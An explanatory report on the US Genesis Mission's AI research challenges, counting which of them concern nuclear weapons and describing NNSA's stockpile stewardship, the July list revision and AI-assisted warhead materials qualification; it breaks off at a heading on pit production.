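# Nuclear weapons problems among the Genesis Mission's first public challenges

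## The Genesis Mission and the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific and engineering research with artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy, which funds much of the country's physics research and also builds and maintains its nuclear warheads. On 12 February 2026 the department published a list of 26 problems for the program to work on. Most concern civilian subjects such as the electricity grid, fusion power and water supply. In *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Scientific American counted seven about nuclear weapons and national security, while the department itself assigns eight to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its warhead agency.

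### What the executive order set up

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He gave the mission five aims: faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", a more productive workforce and a better return on public research money. The resources he wanted to bring together included "production plants, and national security sites". The order otherwise contains little about weapons, and the word "nuclear" appears only once, in an item on fission and fusion energy.

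The rules for choosing problems were loose. Within 60 days, the secretary of energy had to send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges "of national importance". The challenges had to span priority fields, and the order gives six examples: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Nuclear weapons are not among the examples, but the department could still add weapons problems. The adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with proposals from other agencies, and the secretary must update it every year. When the department published its 26 challenges, Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quoted the overall goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

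Most of the building work under the order goes into a computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. It is to provide six things:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- AI frameworks, including agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models (large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields;
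- access to government, commercial and open datasets;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The last item extends the platform beyond computing to workshops and factories, where much of NNSA's work happens. According to the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the department plans to connect the platform to NNSA's production and experimental facilities and to run it in open, restricted and classified versions. The department wants hundreds of agents working on long scientific tasks at the same time.

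Department of Energy slides from March 2026 show teams funded by NNSA building the platform alongside teams funded by the department's Office of Science. Researchers could apply for grants to work on most of the civilian challenges through an open competition, while NNSA chooses projects for the security challenges through its own process.

A year after the order, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the department had unveiled the platform and that around 15 federal agencies had joined. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the program and described it to Wilkinson as a decade-long endeavor.

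### Why one department has both particle physics and warheads

The Department of Energy's combination of weapons work and scientific research goes back to the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos in New Mexico was the project's bomb-design laboratory; Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State made its uranium and plutonium. In 1946 Congress handed this complex to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission kept designing and building bombs, but it also paid for reactors and particle accelerators, partly because the same people and instruments were useful for both weapons and research. Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s, and in 1977 its laboratories and weapons plants passed to the new Department of Energy.

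The department now has 17 national laboratories. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that the department is a sensible home for a large AI research program because it already has the laboratories and the computers.

Congress set up NNSA in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, after security failures at the weapons laboratories. It maintains and produces warheads, works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and supplies reactors for the navy's ships and submarines. Warheads account for about 84% of the money NNSA requested for fiscal 2027, according to the department's figures. The military owns the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry the warheads, and it tells NNSA what it needs.

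NNSA does this work through three weapons laboratories and a handful of other sites. Contractors run all of them.

| Site | State | Main work for NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | New Mexico | Designs nuclear explosives; makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | California | Designs nuclear explosives; runs the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser |
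| Sandia National Laboratories | New Mexico, California | Engineers the non-nuclear parts, such as those that arm and fire a weapon |
| Pantex Plant | Texas | Assembles, inspects and dismantles warheads |
| Y-12 National Security Complex | Tennessee | Makes uranium parts |
| Kansas City National Security Campus | Missouri | Makes and buys non-nuclear parts |
| Savannah River Site | South Carolina | Supplies tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen; preparing to make pits |
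| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada | Hosts experiments at the former nuclear test site |

NNSA calls the laboratories "design agencies" and the plants "production agencies", although Los Alamos is both. One of the February challenges is about the handoff between the two groups.

*The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026), published in August 2026, describes a crash test at Sandia in which rockets drove a weapons transporter loaded with mock warheads into a barrier. Sandia's engineers will use the data to simulate other kinds of crash. On 30 September, NNSA set off conventional explosives underground at the Nevada site to improve US methods for detecting small nuclear explosions in other countries (NNSA, 2026).

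Livermore's laser is more directly related to nuclear weapons. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group, describes it as mostly a machine for imitating the temperatures and densities inside an exploding nuclear weapon. The group argues that the public should closely watch Livermore's part in Genesis because the lab combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power.

### Looking after warheads without exploding them

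The United States has conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests since 1945, the last of them under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing that autumn, and later presidents kept to it. The country signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification three years later, so the halt is a matter of policy rather than a requirement of a treaty in force.

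Before 1992, designers who doubted a warhead could test it by exploding one. The stockpile stewardship program replaced those tests. Every year technicians take apart a sample of warheads and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes, because plutonium decays and explosives and plastics alter with age. Scientists then measure how the altered materials behave. At Los Alamos they use giant x-ray machines to film mock weapon materials as they implode. In Nevada they compress real plutonium with explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

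None of these experiments reproduces a whole nuclear explosion, so the laboratories also rely on simulation. Physicists feed the measurements into supercomputer models of a complete weapon and check the models against records of the old tests. For each critical stage of the explosion, they then estimate a margin, M, and an uncertainty, U. M is the amount by which the expected performance exceeds the minimum the weapon needs to work, and U is how far the estimate of M could be wrong. If M/U is comfortably above 1, the laboratories have grounds for confidence, but if it is close to 1, they need better data, a repair or a different design. Better simulation can shrink U, which is one reason NNSA has bought so many supercomputers and is now interested in AI.

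Once a year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories judge whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable, and whether resolving any problem requires a nuclear explosive test. The commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, gives a separate assessment. The conclusions go through the secretaries of energy and defense to the president and then to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires the head of NNSA to send Congress a detailed stewardship plan every two years.

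The future of the testing halt is less certain than it was. In the autumn of 2025, Trump directed the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that testing is the job of the Department of Energy, which tests weapons all the time without nuclear explosions. Later statements from the vice president and the secretary of defense did not make clear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. The experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* agreed that full US tests would lead other countries to test too, helping them catch up with American knowledge. The April 2026 budget proposal had no line for testing nuclear weapons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

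### Maintenance and modernization

Maintenance keeps an existing warhead working as its designers intended. Technicians replace short-lived parts, including the tritium supply, half of which decays in about twelve years. In modernization, engineers rebuild an old warhead with new components, adapt it into a new variant or design a new one. The two can overlap, because rebuilding a warhead usually extends its life as well as changing it.

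The Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 budget request covers seven NNSA warhead modernization programs at once and includes the goal of producing 80 pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible". One of the seven is the B61-13, a new variant of an air-dropped bomb. NNSA completed the first unit in May 2025, almost a year early.

NNSA has also changed how it describes itself. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), its administrator wrote that the agency's science and engineering demonstrated the credibility of the stockpile. In April 2026, a new administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee that NNSA was no longer solely a scientific stewardship organization. He wanted it to field "a more diverse, flexible, and effective deterrent" and to restore production of pits, explosives and other components. Some members of Congress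 don't treat these plans as settled. They used the year's budget hearings to discuss warhead development, the strategy and cost of making pits, and testing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

Several of the Genesis challenges are about making new materials, components and weapons sooner and at lower cost. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) presents the program's national security side in terms that sound mostly like stewardship, as keeping the stockpile safe and reliable while speeding up work on defense materials. A warhead with new parts also raises a harder technical question than one that has aged, because the further its design moves from those tested before 1992, the less the old test records can prove about it.

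### Three AI terms

A *digital twin* is a computer model of one object, plant or process, which its operators keep up to date with data from the real thing. In a civilian nuclear power station, for example, a twin could take in readings from the reactor's instruments and show operators in real time what the readings mean.

A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. Developers run the full simulation many times, then train a neural network to predict its output. A water forecaster could use a surrogate to estimate river flows with a fraction of the computing that a full climate model needs. However, a surrogate is reliable only for cases that resemble its training data, and it carries over any error in the simulation.

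In an *agentic workflow*, AI models plan a series of steps and use software or equipment to carry them out, with people approving some or all of the steps. At a company that designs power reactors, one agent might run a cooling simulation and another might draft the matching part of the license application for an engineer to check.

### The form of a challenge

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the February list, gives each of the 26 problems a single page under the same four headings. The entry on the electricity grid is typical:

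| Heading | What the department wrote about the grid |
|---|---|
| Challenge | Data centers, factories and electrification are raising demand on a grid that already has reliability problems |
| AI Solution | Machine learning on newly combined data, with the aim of decisions 20 to 100 times faster and at least a 10% improvement in cost and reliability |
| Justification | Utilities have the data but little appetite for risk; the department has computers, expertise and places to test |
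| National Impact | Cheaper, more reliable and more secure electricity |

"Justification" here means the case for giving the problem to the Department of Energy. NNSA usually cites its classified archives, secure computers and specialized facilities there. All four parts mostly lack evidence that the proposed AI would work. The entries state aims, not results, and figures such as the grid's 10% are targets. On 24 June 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform (NNSA, 2026).

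## Which of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons

Eight of the 26 challenges on the February list, or 31%, concern nuclear weapons or nuclear threats. Five are about making or maintaining American warheads, and three are about nuclear dangers from others, such as smuggled material, foreign weapons programs and attacks. The other 18 are civilian. Journalists and analysts found between five and ten nuclear challenges in the same document, mostly because they counted different things.

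### Sorting the February list

A challenge counts as a nuclear weapons challenge here if the Department of Energy assigns the work to NNSA and the text names weapons, deterrence or a nuclear threat. NNSA's involvement alone doesn't prove that the work concerns warheads, because NNSA also supplies reactors for the navy. The phrase "national security" isn't enough either, since it appears in five of the civilian entries, including those on power reactors and critical minerals. In the February document, each criterion used alone gives the same eight entries.

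The titles don't always show whether a challenge concerns nuclear weapons. In "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities," the Department of Energy describes NNSA's own test sites and expects faster decisions about the weapons stockpile, although the title could easily refer to research reactors. "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research" covers the classified records of nuclear weapon tests.

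The table sorts all 26 by group and gives the page on which each one appears.

| Group | Page | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 12 | Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Developing and approving materials for warheads |
| Weapons | 21 | Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Digitizing weapon test records and other nuclear archives |
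| Weapons | 22 | Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Getting more out of NNSA's experiments |
| Weapons | 23 | Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Linking weapon designers and manufacturers |
| Weapons | 25 | Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Speeding up safety reviews at hazardous NNSA facilities |
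| Nuclear threats | 20 | Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Responding to nuclear and radiological emergencies |
| Nuclear threats | 24 | Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats | Spotting signs of proliferation |
| Nuclear threats | 26 | Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures | Tracing nuclear material and debris to a source |
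| Civilian | 1 | Reenvisioning Advanced Manufacturing and Industrial Productivity | Factories and industrial processes |
| Civilian | 2 | Reimagining Construction and Operation of Buildings | Cheaper construction and lower energy bills |
| Civilian | 3 | Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution | Biofuels, chemicals and other biological products |
| Civilian | 4 | Securing America's Critical Minerals Supply | Domestic minerals and substitutes |
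| Civilian | 5 | Delivering Nuclear Energy That is Faster, Safer, Cheaper | Power reactors |
| Civilian | 6 | Accelerating Delivery of Fusion Energy | Fusion power |
| Civilian | 7 | Transforming Nuclear Cleanup and Restoration | Radioactive waste |
| Civilian | 8 | Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI | Programs for quantum computers |
| Civilian | 9 | Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery | Quantum computers, sensors and networks |
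| Civilian | 10 | Recentering Microelectronics in America | Computer chips |
| Civilian | 11 | Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers | Data centers and their power supply |
| Civilian | 13 | Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories | Robotic experiments |
| Civilian | 14 | Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality | New materials for energy and industry |
| Civilian | 15 | Enhancing Particle Accelerators for Discovery | Running accelerators with less manual tuning |
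| Civilian | 16 | Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos | Combining data from physics experiments |
| Civilian | 17 | Predicting U.S. Water for Energy | Water forecasts |
| Civilian | 18 | Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy | The electricity grid |
| Civilian | 19 | Unleashing Subsurface Strategic Energy Assets | Oil, gas and geothermal energy |

A few of the classifications are debatable, including that of the cleanup challenge, which deals with about 90 million gallons of radioactive tank waste, most of it left over from making plutonium for warheads. It is grouped with the civilian entries because the department assigns the work to its Office of Environmental Management and the goal is to treat the waste. Counting waste from weapons production would raise the number of nuclear weapons challenges from eight to nine.

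Two challenges partly fit both the weapons and threats groups. The department justifies the attribution challenge partly as support for deterrence, because an attacker who expects investigators to trace the material has more reason to fear American retaliation. It belongs with the threats because analysts would use the AI on material of unknown origin, not on the US stockpile. The historic archive mainly serves weapons work, but the department also sees a use for it in verifying treaties.

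### The Scientific American article

The count of seven comes from Sarah Scoles, a science journalist who has written a book about nuclear weapons. Scientific American published her article online on 16 June 2026 and printed it in the July issue as "Let There Be Weapons". The magazine wrote in the online headline that Genesis "puts AI to work on nuclear weapons". Below the headline, it wrote that the department bills the program as a push for scientific discovery but that the first public challenges "tell a different story".

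Scoles's main point was that most public descriptions of Genesis emphasize science, while the list of challenges shows a more military side to the program. She wrote that the department likewise prefers to talk about supernovas and disease modeling rather than its warheads.

She then described the last seven challenges in the document, on pages 20 to 26. Three concern emergency response, nuclear forensics (working out where nuclear material or a detonated device came from) and nonproliferation. The other four concern the American arsenal and cover the archive of old tests, running experiments, safety planning at hazardous facilities and the handoff from designers to manufacturers.

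Scoles left out the materials challenge on page 12, which would have strengthened her case. It has "Strategic Deterrence" in its title and is the only one of the 26 entries to mention plutonium. AI agents would invent and test new methods of purifying it.

She didn't explain how she chose her seven, but the document's layout may be the reason. The first eleven challenges follow the sequence of priority fields in Trump's executive order, from advanced manufacturing to semiconductors, with related subjects such as buildings and data centers in between. The rest form three runs, each in alphabetical order. The last run consists of seven NNSA challenges and looks like a complete set. The materials challenge comes first in an earlier run, before autonomous laboratories, civilian materials, particle accelerators and fundamental physics, so anyone who took the last run for all of NNSA's challenges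 would miss it.

Scoles asked two outside experts for comment, Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI and Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's headquarters did not respond. The article therefore includes no account from anyone who would carry out the weapons work, and its description of the challenges is based on the department's outlines.

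Lin's comments were less alarming than the headline. He sees AI as the next stage in a long history of applying computers to weapons, and he expects that, like computers, it can be useful for every part of that work. He told Scoles that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants a machine to decide to launch an attack, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear about AI and nuclear weapons together. He described a scale from stupid, such as AI control of launches, to benign, such as a grammar checker for a policy memo. Scoles placed the Genesis plans somewhere in between, with the challenge on weapon design and production nearer the frightening end.

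Lin was concerned about misplaced trust. He said many people think of AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth, and "it can't". Scoles connected the warning especially to judgments about real or suspected attacks, which the emergency response and attribution challenges cover.

Sokhansanj saw Genesis as a way to direct the department's scattered laboratories and computers toward a single strategic objective. He also thought that faster science could have dangerous results, such as biology research that reveals how to make a bioweapon, and he suggested using some of the program's resources for countermeasures and cybersecurity. He thought much of the rest of the list was closer to national security than it first appears, because a lot of the department's science is dual use, with both civilian and military applications.

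### Why other readers got different numbers

The highest count comes from Power Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*, an article for the electricity industry published soon after the list. Its author, Sonal Patel, wrote that ten of the 26 challenges pertained to nuclear systems, which can include commercial reactors and waste as well as weapons. She described only nine under that heading: one on power reactors, one on cleanup and the same seven NNSA challenges that Scoles later picked.

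The missing tenth challenge is almost certainly the one on materials. Patel's article covers 24 of the 26 challenges, leaving out only that one and the one on autonomous laboratories, which isn't specifically nuclear. She grouped fusion with other energy sources. If she had counted it as nuclear, her total would have been eleven.

Patel also interpreted one of the weapons entries, the experiments challenge, in civilian terms, writing that it would shorten the time needed to qualify advanced fuels and reactor concepts. Neither appears in the department's entry. The department hopes to speed up decisions about stockpile stewardship and deterrence.

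Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's magazine, gave five examples of challenges related to nuclear energy, and three of them were NNSA challenges, on historic data, experimental capacity and red tape. It described the archive of historic data as information about nuclear science and did not mention that the archive includes data from weapon tests. Readers in the power industry evidently assumed that a title with the word "nuclear" in it was about reactors.

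IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies science policy, sorted all 26 in an appendix to its own assessment of Genesis. Its "National Security" group has six entries. Five are NNSA challenges and the sixth is critical minerals. The other three NNSA challenges are scattered:

- the experiments challenge is under basic science, alongside particle accelerators and quantum computing;
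- the red tape challenge is under cost reduction, alongside buildings and the electricity grid;
- the historic data challenge has a category of its own.

These choices make sense if the aim is to group challenges by the kind of job AI would do. Scheduling an experiment or searching safety documents is a similar problem at a weapons site and at a university. But the grouping hides who would use the results. IFP acknowledged substantial overlap between its categories. It was also aware of the weapons work, since the same assessment listed "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" among the program's security aims.

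| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Share of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Magazine | Nuclear systems, civilian or military | 10 | 38% |
| Both tests above | NNSA work on weapons or nuclear threats | 8 | 31% |
| Scientific American | Nuclear weapons and national security | 7 | 27% |
| IFP | National security, including critical minerals | 6 | 23% |
| Nuclear News | Examples related to nuclear energy | 5 | 19% |
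| Both tests, weapons only | Making or maintaining warheads | 5 | 19% |

The two fives at the bottom of the table overlap in only three entries.

### How far the headline holds

The headline is accurate. Five of the challenges would apply AI to making or maintaining nuclear weapons, one more than Scoles described. Her figure of seven is slightly below the total number of NNSA challenges, but it overstates the number that involve weapons work because three of the seven concern threats from other people.

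The line about "a different story" is harder to defend. Eighteen of the 26 challenges (69%) are civilian, so most of the list matches the Department of Energy's description of Genesis as a program for science and energy. The department was also open about the rest. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), its press release of 12 February, named national security as one of three missions that the challenges span and quoted NNSA's Brandon Williams on using AI for work that included "modernizing our nuclear deterrent".

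Scoles's point about emphasis is better supported. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told the American Institute of Physics that the program "begins and ends with, we want to do better science". NNSA had eight of the 26 challenges but only one of the nine examples in the February press release. That example was the historic data challenge, which the department summarized as digitizing eight decades of nuclear research to inform decisions about energy and security. The summary didn't mention weapon tests.

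The department's other publicity varied in how much attention it gave to nuclear weapons. Its April 2026 fact sheet put the nuclear stockpile at the center of the program's national security side. A month later, *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a set of slides about the program, described that side as securing critical materials, speeding up manufacturing and discovering materials for defense and industry. Nuclear weapons don't appear in the slides, although "nuclear security and non-proliferation" is the last item in a list of AI uses. Someone who saw only the slides or the press release would probably underestimate the weapons work.

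These percentages measure shares of the list's entries, not of money or staff, so 31% of the entries could be a much larger or smaller part of the effort. IFP found that the challenges came largely from research already under way at the department's laboratories. Its examples were civilian, but if NNSA's entries also came from existing research, the laboratories would have applied AI to some of these weapons problems without Genesis.

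### What became of the eight in July

The February list was replaced after five months. In the department's press release, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had said he looked forward to adding challenges from other federal agencies. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reported that he presented the new list on 22 July 2026, together with more than $5 billion in federal commitments. More than 15 agencies had worked on the list.

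The full text, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, has 33 entries in five groups:

| Group on the July list | Entries | Nuclear weapons or nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|
| Helping Americans Live Longer, Healthier Lives | 4 | 0 |
| Building American Industrial Strength | 5 | 0 |
| Delivering Reliable Infrastructure and Energy Affordability | 7 | 0 |
| Extending the Frontiers of American Discovery | 8 | 0 |
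| Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 6 |

The six nuclear entries are on pages 32 to 37 and make up 18% of the list. The Department of Energy later posted its own edition with corrected spelling and the same 33 challenges.

This time the two tests select different challenges, and only the six entries that pass both count. Seven entries name NNSA, but one of them is about biological threats, where the agency would contribute its experience of using AI in settings where mistakes have very serious consequences. Eight entries refer to nuclear weapons, deterrence or nuclear threats, but the department doesn't assign two of them to NNSA: the microelectronics challenge, which now includes a promise of faster production of chips for the nuclear deterrent, and a new challenge on checking the security of software, which lists nuclear forces among the systems that depend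 on it.

Four of the eight February challenges kept an entry of their own, two of them under altered titles. The other four lost theirs.

| February challenge | On the July list |
|---|---|
| Materials for strategic deterrence | Own entry, same title (page 33) |
| Nuclear threat assessment and response | Own entry, same title (page 34) |
| Attribution of nuclear and radiological signatures | Own entry; "and Radiological" gone from the title (page 35) |
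| Safeguarding nuclear materials | Own entry, now "Detecting, Locating, Identifying, and Characterizing Proliferation Threats" (page 36) |
| Experimental capacity | No entry; mostly absorbed into "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes" (page 37) |
| Design and production | No entry; mostly absorbed into page 37, with some overlap with the new entry on page 32 |
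| Historic data | No entry; page 37 proposes using historical stockpile information but has no plan to digitize the archive |
| Streamlining production and removing red tape | No entry; page 37 complains of "document-heavy workflows" but doesn't take up safety reviews |

The experiments and design challenges have clear successors on page 37. The historic data challenge has only a partial match. AI agents would still draw on old information, but the text no longer mentions scanning and labeling the paper records, which would have to happen first. The match for the red tape challenge is even weaker. Slow paperwork is still listed as a problem, but the safety rules that were the subject of the February entry are missing. These omissions don't establish that NNSA has abandoned either project.

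Page 32 has a new challenge, "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems", which the Department of Energy shares with the Department of War. It covers both conventional and nuclear weapons. Including it, the July list has three entries about making or maintaining nuclear weapons, down from five. The number of entries about nuclear threats is unchanged.

All eighteen civilian challenges, by contrast, stayed on the list. Some became broader. The entry on buildings, for example, now also covers roads, bridges, ports and runways. The list also gained nine non-nuclear challenges, on subjects such as childhood cancer, veterans' health, data from space missions and biological threats.

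The fall in the nuclear share from 31% to 18% therefore overstates any retreat from weapons work. Part of the fall comes from the new subjects that other agencies brought, and part from merging four February challenges into one, on page 37. If the department had kept those four separate, nine of 36 entries would have been nuclear, or 25%. By that count, merging accounts for slightly more than half of the drop.

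The administration was also more open about the weapons entries in July than it had been in February. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described 18 challenges, of which three were nuclear: weapon components, materials for deterrence, and attribution. That is 17%, almost exactly the nuclear share of the full list. But it listed weapon components under "Building American Industrial Strength", where the full document has no nuclear weapons entries. It also named a challenge on natural resources that doesn't appear in the full document under that title.

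By November 2026 the public emphasis had returned to civilian work. The Department of Energy's web page about the challenges described nine projects in fields such as reactor design, mineral recovery and particle physics. All nine belonged to civilian challenges, although Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each led one. The page is weak evidence of how far the weapons projects have progressed, because NNSA runs its security projects separately and much of that work is classified.

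## Making and certifying materials for warheads

The materials challenge covers the nuclear and non-nuclear materials in warheads. In the February list, the Department of Energy wrote that NNSA has trouble discovering, manufacturing and qualifying them. Qualifying a material means formally showing that it meets the requirements for use in a weapon. The department wants a single AI-assisted process that runs from a material's first formula to the finished product, with less testing. It also wants AI agents to develop new ways of purifying plutonium in days instead of months.

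### How a material qualifies

A recent example is binary alloy, the material of a warhead's radiation case, which encloses essential components. For 20 years the United States could not make it and relied on a limited stock. In November 2026 NNSA approved the Y-12 plant in Tennessee to resume production. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026), experts from Livermore and Los Alamos first evaluated the manufacturing process and the finished material.

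Certifying a part requires examining how it was made, because nobody can check every property of the part without destroying it. Good samples from one batch are weak evidence about the next unless the plant makes both the same way. A new supplier or a different furnace can change a metal's internal structure even if the recipe stays the same.

The department didn't say how long the binary alloy work took, but qualification is slow for some general reasons. Warheads stay in service for decades, so engineers need to know how a material will age and whether it will react with the materials around it. They can use heat to speed up aging, but they have to show that heating causes the same changes as normal aging. Few buildings can handle plutonium or high explosives, so experiments have to wait for space. The people who make, evaluate and approve a material also work for different organizations,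 often in different states.

### The proposed loop

The February entry describes a cycle that ends in an application for approval:

1. Physics simulations on supercomputers screen candidate materials and pick out the promising ones.
2. Robotic laboratories run experiments on those candidates, with help from in-line sensors, which take measurements during manufacturing.
3. The results go back into the computer model, which should make its next predictions more accurate.
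4. During production, software watches for anomalies and corrects the process before the plant finishes a bad part.
5. Software assembles the evidence into a "risk-based" qualification package, which presumably concentrates on the failures that would matter most. NNSA's sites share the package and coordinate their approvals.

Suppose a supplier stops making a plastic used in a warhead. A simulation might narrow 10,000 possible replacements to 50, and robots might test those in a week. If one family of plastics was weaker than predicted, engineers would correct the model and the next 50 candidates would be better. The civilian challenges on materials and autonomous laboratories propose much the same cycle.

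In workshop slides, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) outlined how the Genesis platform could divide such work among AI agents. One agent would propose hypotheses, and others would design experiments, set up simulations, run an automated laboratory and analyze the results. The slides describe a plan for the whole platform, not a working system for warhead materials.

When a model ranks thousands of candidates in a search like this, the top candidate often ranks first partly because the model overestimated it. Engineers therefore need new test results for that candidate that weren't used in the search. They also need to know which results in the package came from experiments and which came from simulations. The department promises not to sacrifice safety or oversight, but it doesn't explain how it would keep experimental and simulated results separate.

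### What less testing would change

The department expects monitoring during production to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". Engineers normally test finished samples, often to destruction, and infer that other parts from the same process are equally good. Under the proposal, the record of how the plant made each part would replace some of that evidence. For example, if sensors showed that castings stayed within the proven temperature range, the plant might cut up fewer of them to test.

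If each part has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that *n* parts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, engineers would need 299 passes in a row. With only 30 passes, they could rule out failure rates above about 9.5%. Any program that tests fewer parts than it needs would have to make up the difference with other evidence. These numbers are an illustration, not NNSA's standard.

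Sensor data can fill this gap only if engineers know which readings predict a failure. To find out, they have to make and break many parts, including some deliberately bad ones, so testing might increase before it decreases. The investment makes more sense for a material that a plant will produce for years than for a small batch, and it doesn't protect against defects that the sensors can't detect.

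Tri-Valley CAREs, the watchdog group near Livermore, argues that faster qualification could change a site's waste, emissions and use of hazardous materials before anyone fully understands the environmental consequences. The group doesn't cite a case in which AI has already caused this, but its concern is reasonable because public review of the weapons sites is already slow and nothing in the challenge would speed it up.

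### What the weapons laboratories have shown so far

There is little public evidence that the loop works for warhead materials. In July 2026, Livermore said it would lead 10 first-phase Genesis projects and join 19 others. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, the 10 include work on materials development, autonomous experiments and precision manufacturing of fusion targets. The group complained that Livermore had not disclosed each project's funding or the facilities involved. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) announced another seven. These awards were for new research, so it was too early for results.

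Older work is not much easier to judge. Savannah River National Laboratory says more than a decade of NNSA spending on AI has produced "prototype capabilities" that should speed up design and manufacturing, but these are far from a qualified material. Aires Tide, the experimental flight vehicle that NNSA announced in June 2026, is a more concrete example of AI in weapons engineering, but it doesn't show that NNSA can qualify a warhead material with fewer tests. The announcement about binary alloy doesn't mention AI.

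None of these announcements describes an explosive, alloy or other warhead material that AI helped find and NNSA then approved, though some successes may be classified.

### How the wording changed in July

The department rewrote parts of the entry for the July list.

| Subject | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's difficulty | Discovering, manufacturing and qualifying materials | Designing, manufacturing and qualifying materials |
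| What should speed up | Development of new materials | Development of new technology, and production |
| Purpose of robotic laboratories and sensors | Running experiments | Accelerating certification |
| Where the results go | Into models of how the material performs | To production, and into new hypotheses and experiments |
| Qualification packages | Software assembles them for sites to share | Not mentioned |
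| Plutonium purification | "Automated AI agents" invent and test methods | "This workflow" invents and tests methods |
| Delivery of components | "Timely" | "Rapid" |

Most of the changes shift the emphasis from inventing materials to producing them. The most substantial change is that the department dropped the qualification packages, because they were the part of the plan that dealt with approvals across sites. The idea may have moved to another July entry, on experiments, design and production, which includes AI tools for planning the qualification of components. The department kept the goal of less testing and didn't explain any of the edits.

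### Purifying plutonium for pits

The United States stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, so NNSA makes new pits, the cores of warheads, with metal from old ones. Plutonium slowly decays into other elements, and one of them, americium, exposes workers to more radiation. Impurities can also change how the metal behaves. Purification removes the unwanted elements and gives the plant a consistent material.

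In the February entry, AI agents would invent and test new purification methods and pass only the best to scientists for review. The department says this would compress "a months-long development process into just days". That refers to the time needed to develop a method, not the time needed to purify a batch of plutonium or make a pit.

The department also doesn't say whether the agents would test methods in simulations or with real plutonium. Simulated tests could plausibly take days. Physical tests would need trained people and space in a glovebox, a sealed compartment in which workers handle the metal through built-in gloves. Scientists who see only the methods the agents select can't easily tell whether the agents rejected a better one.

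### Pit production in 2026

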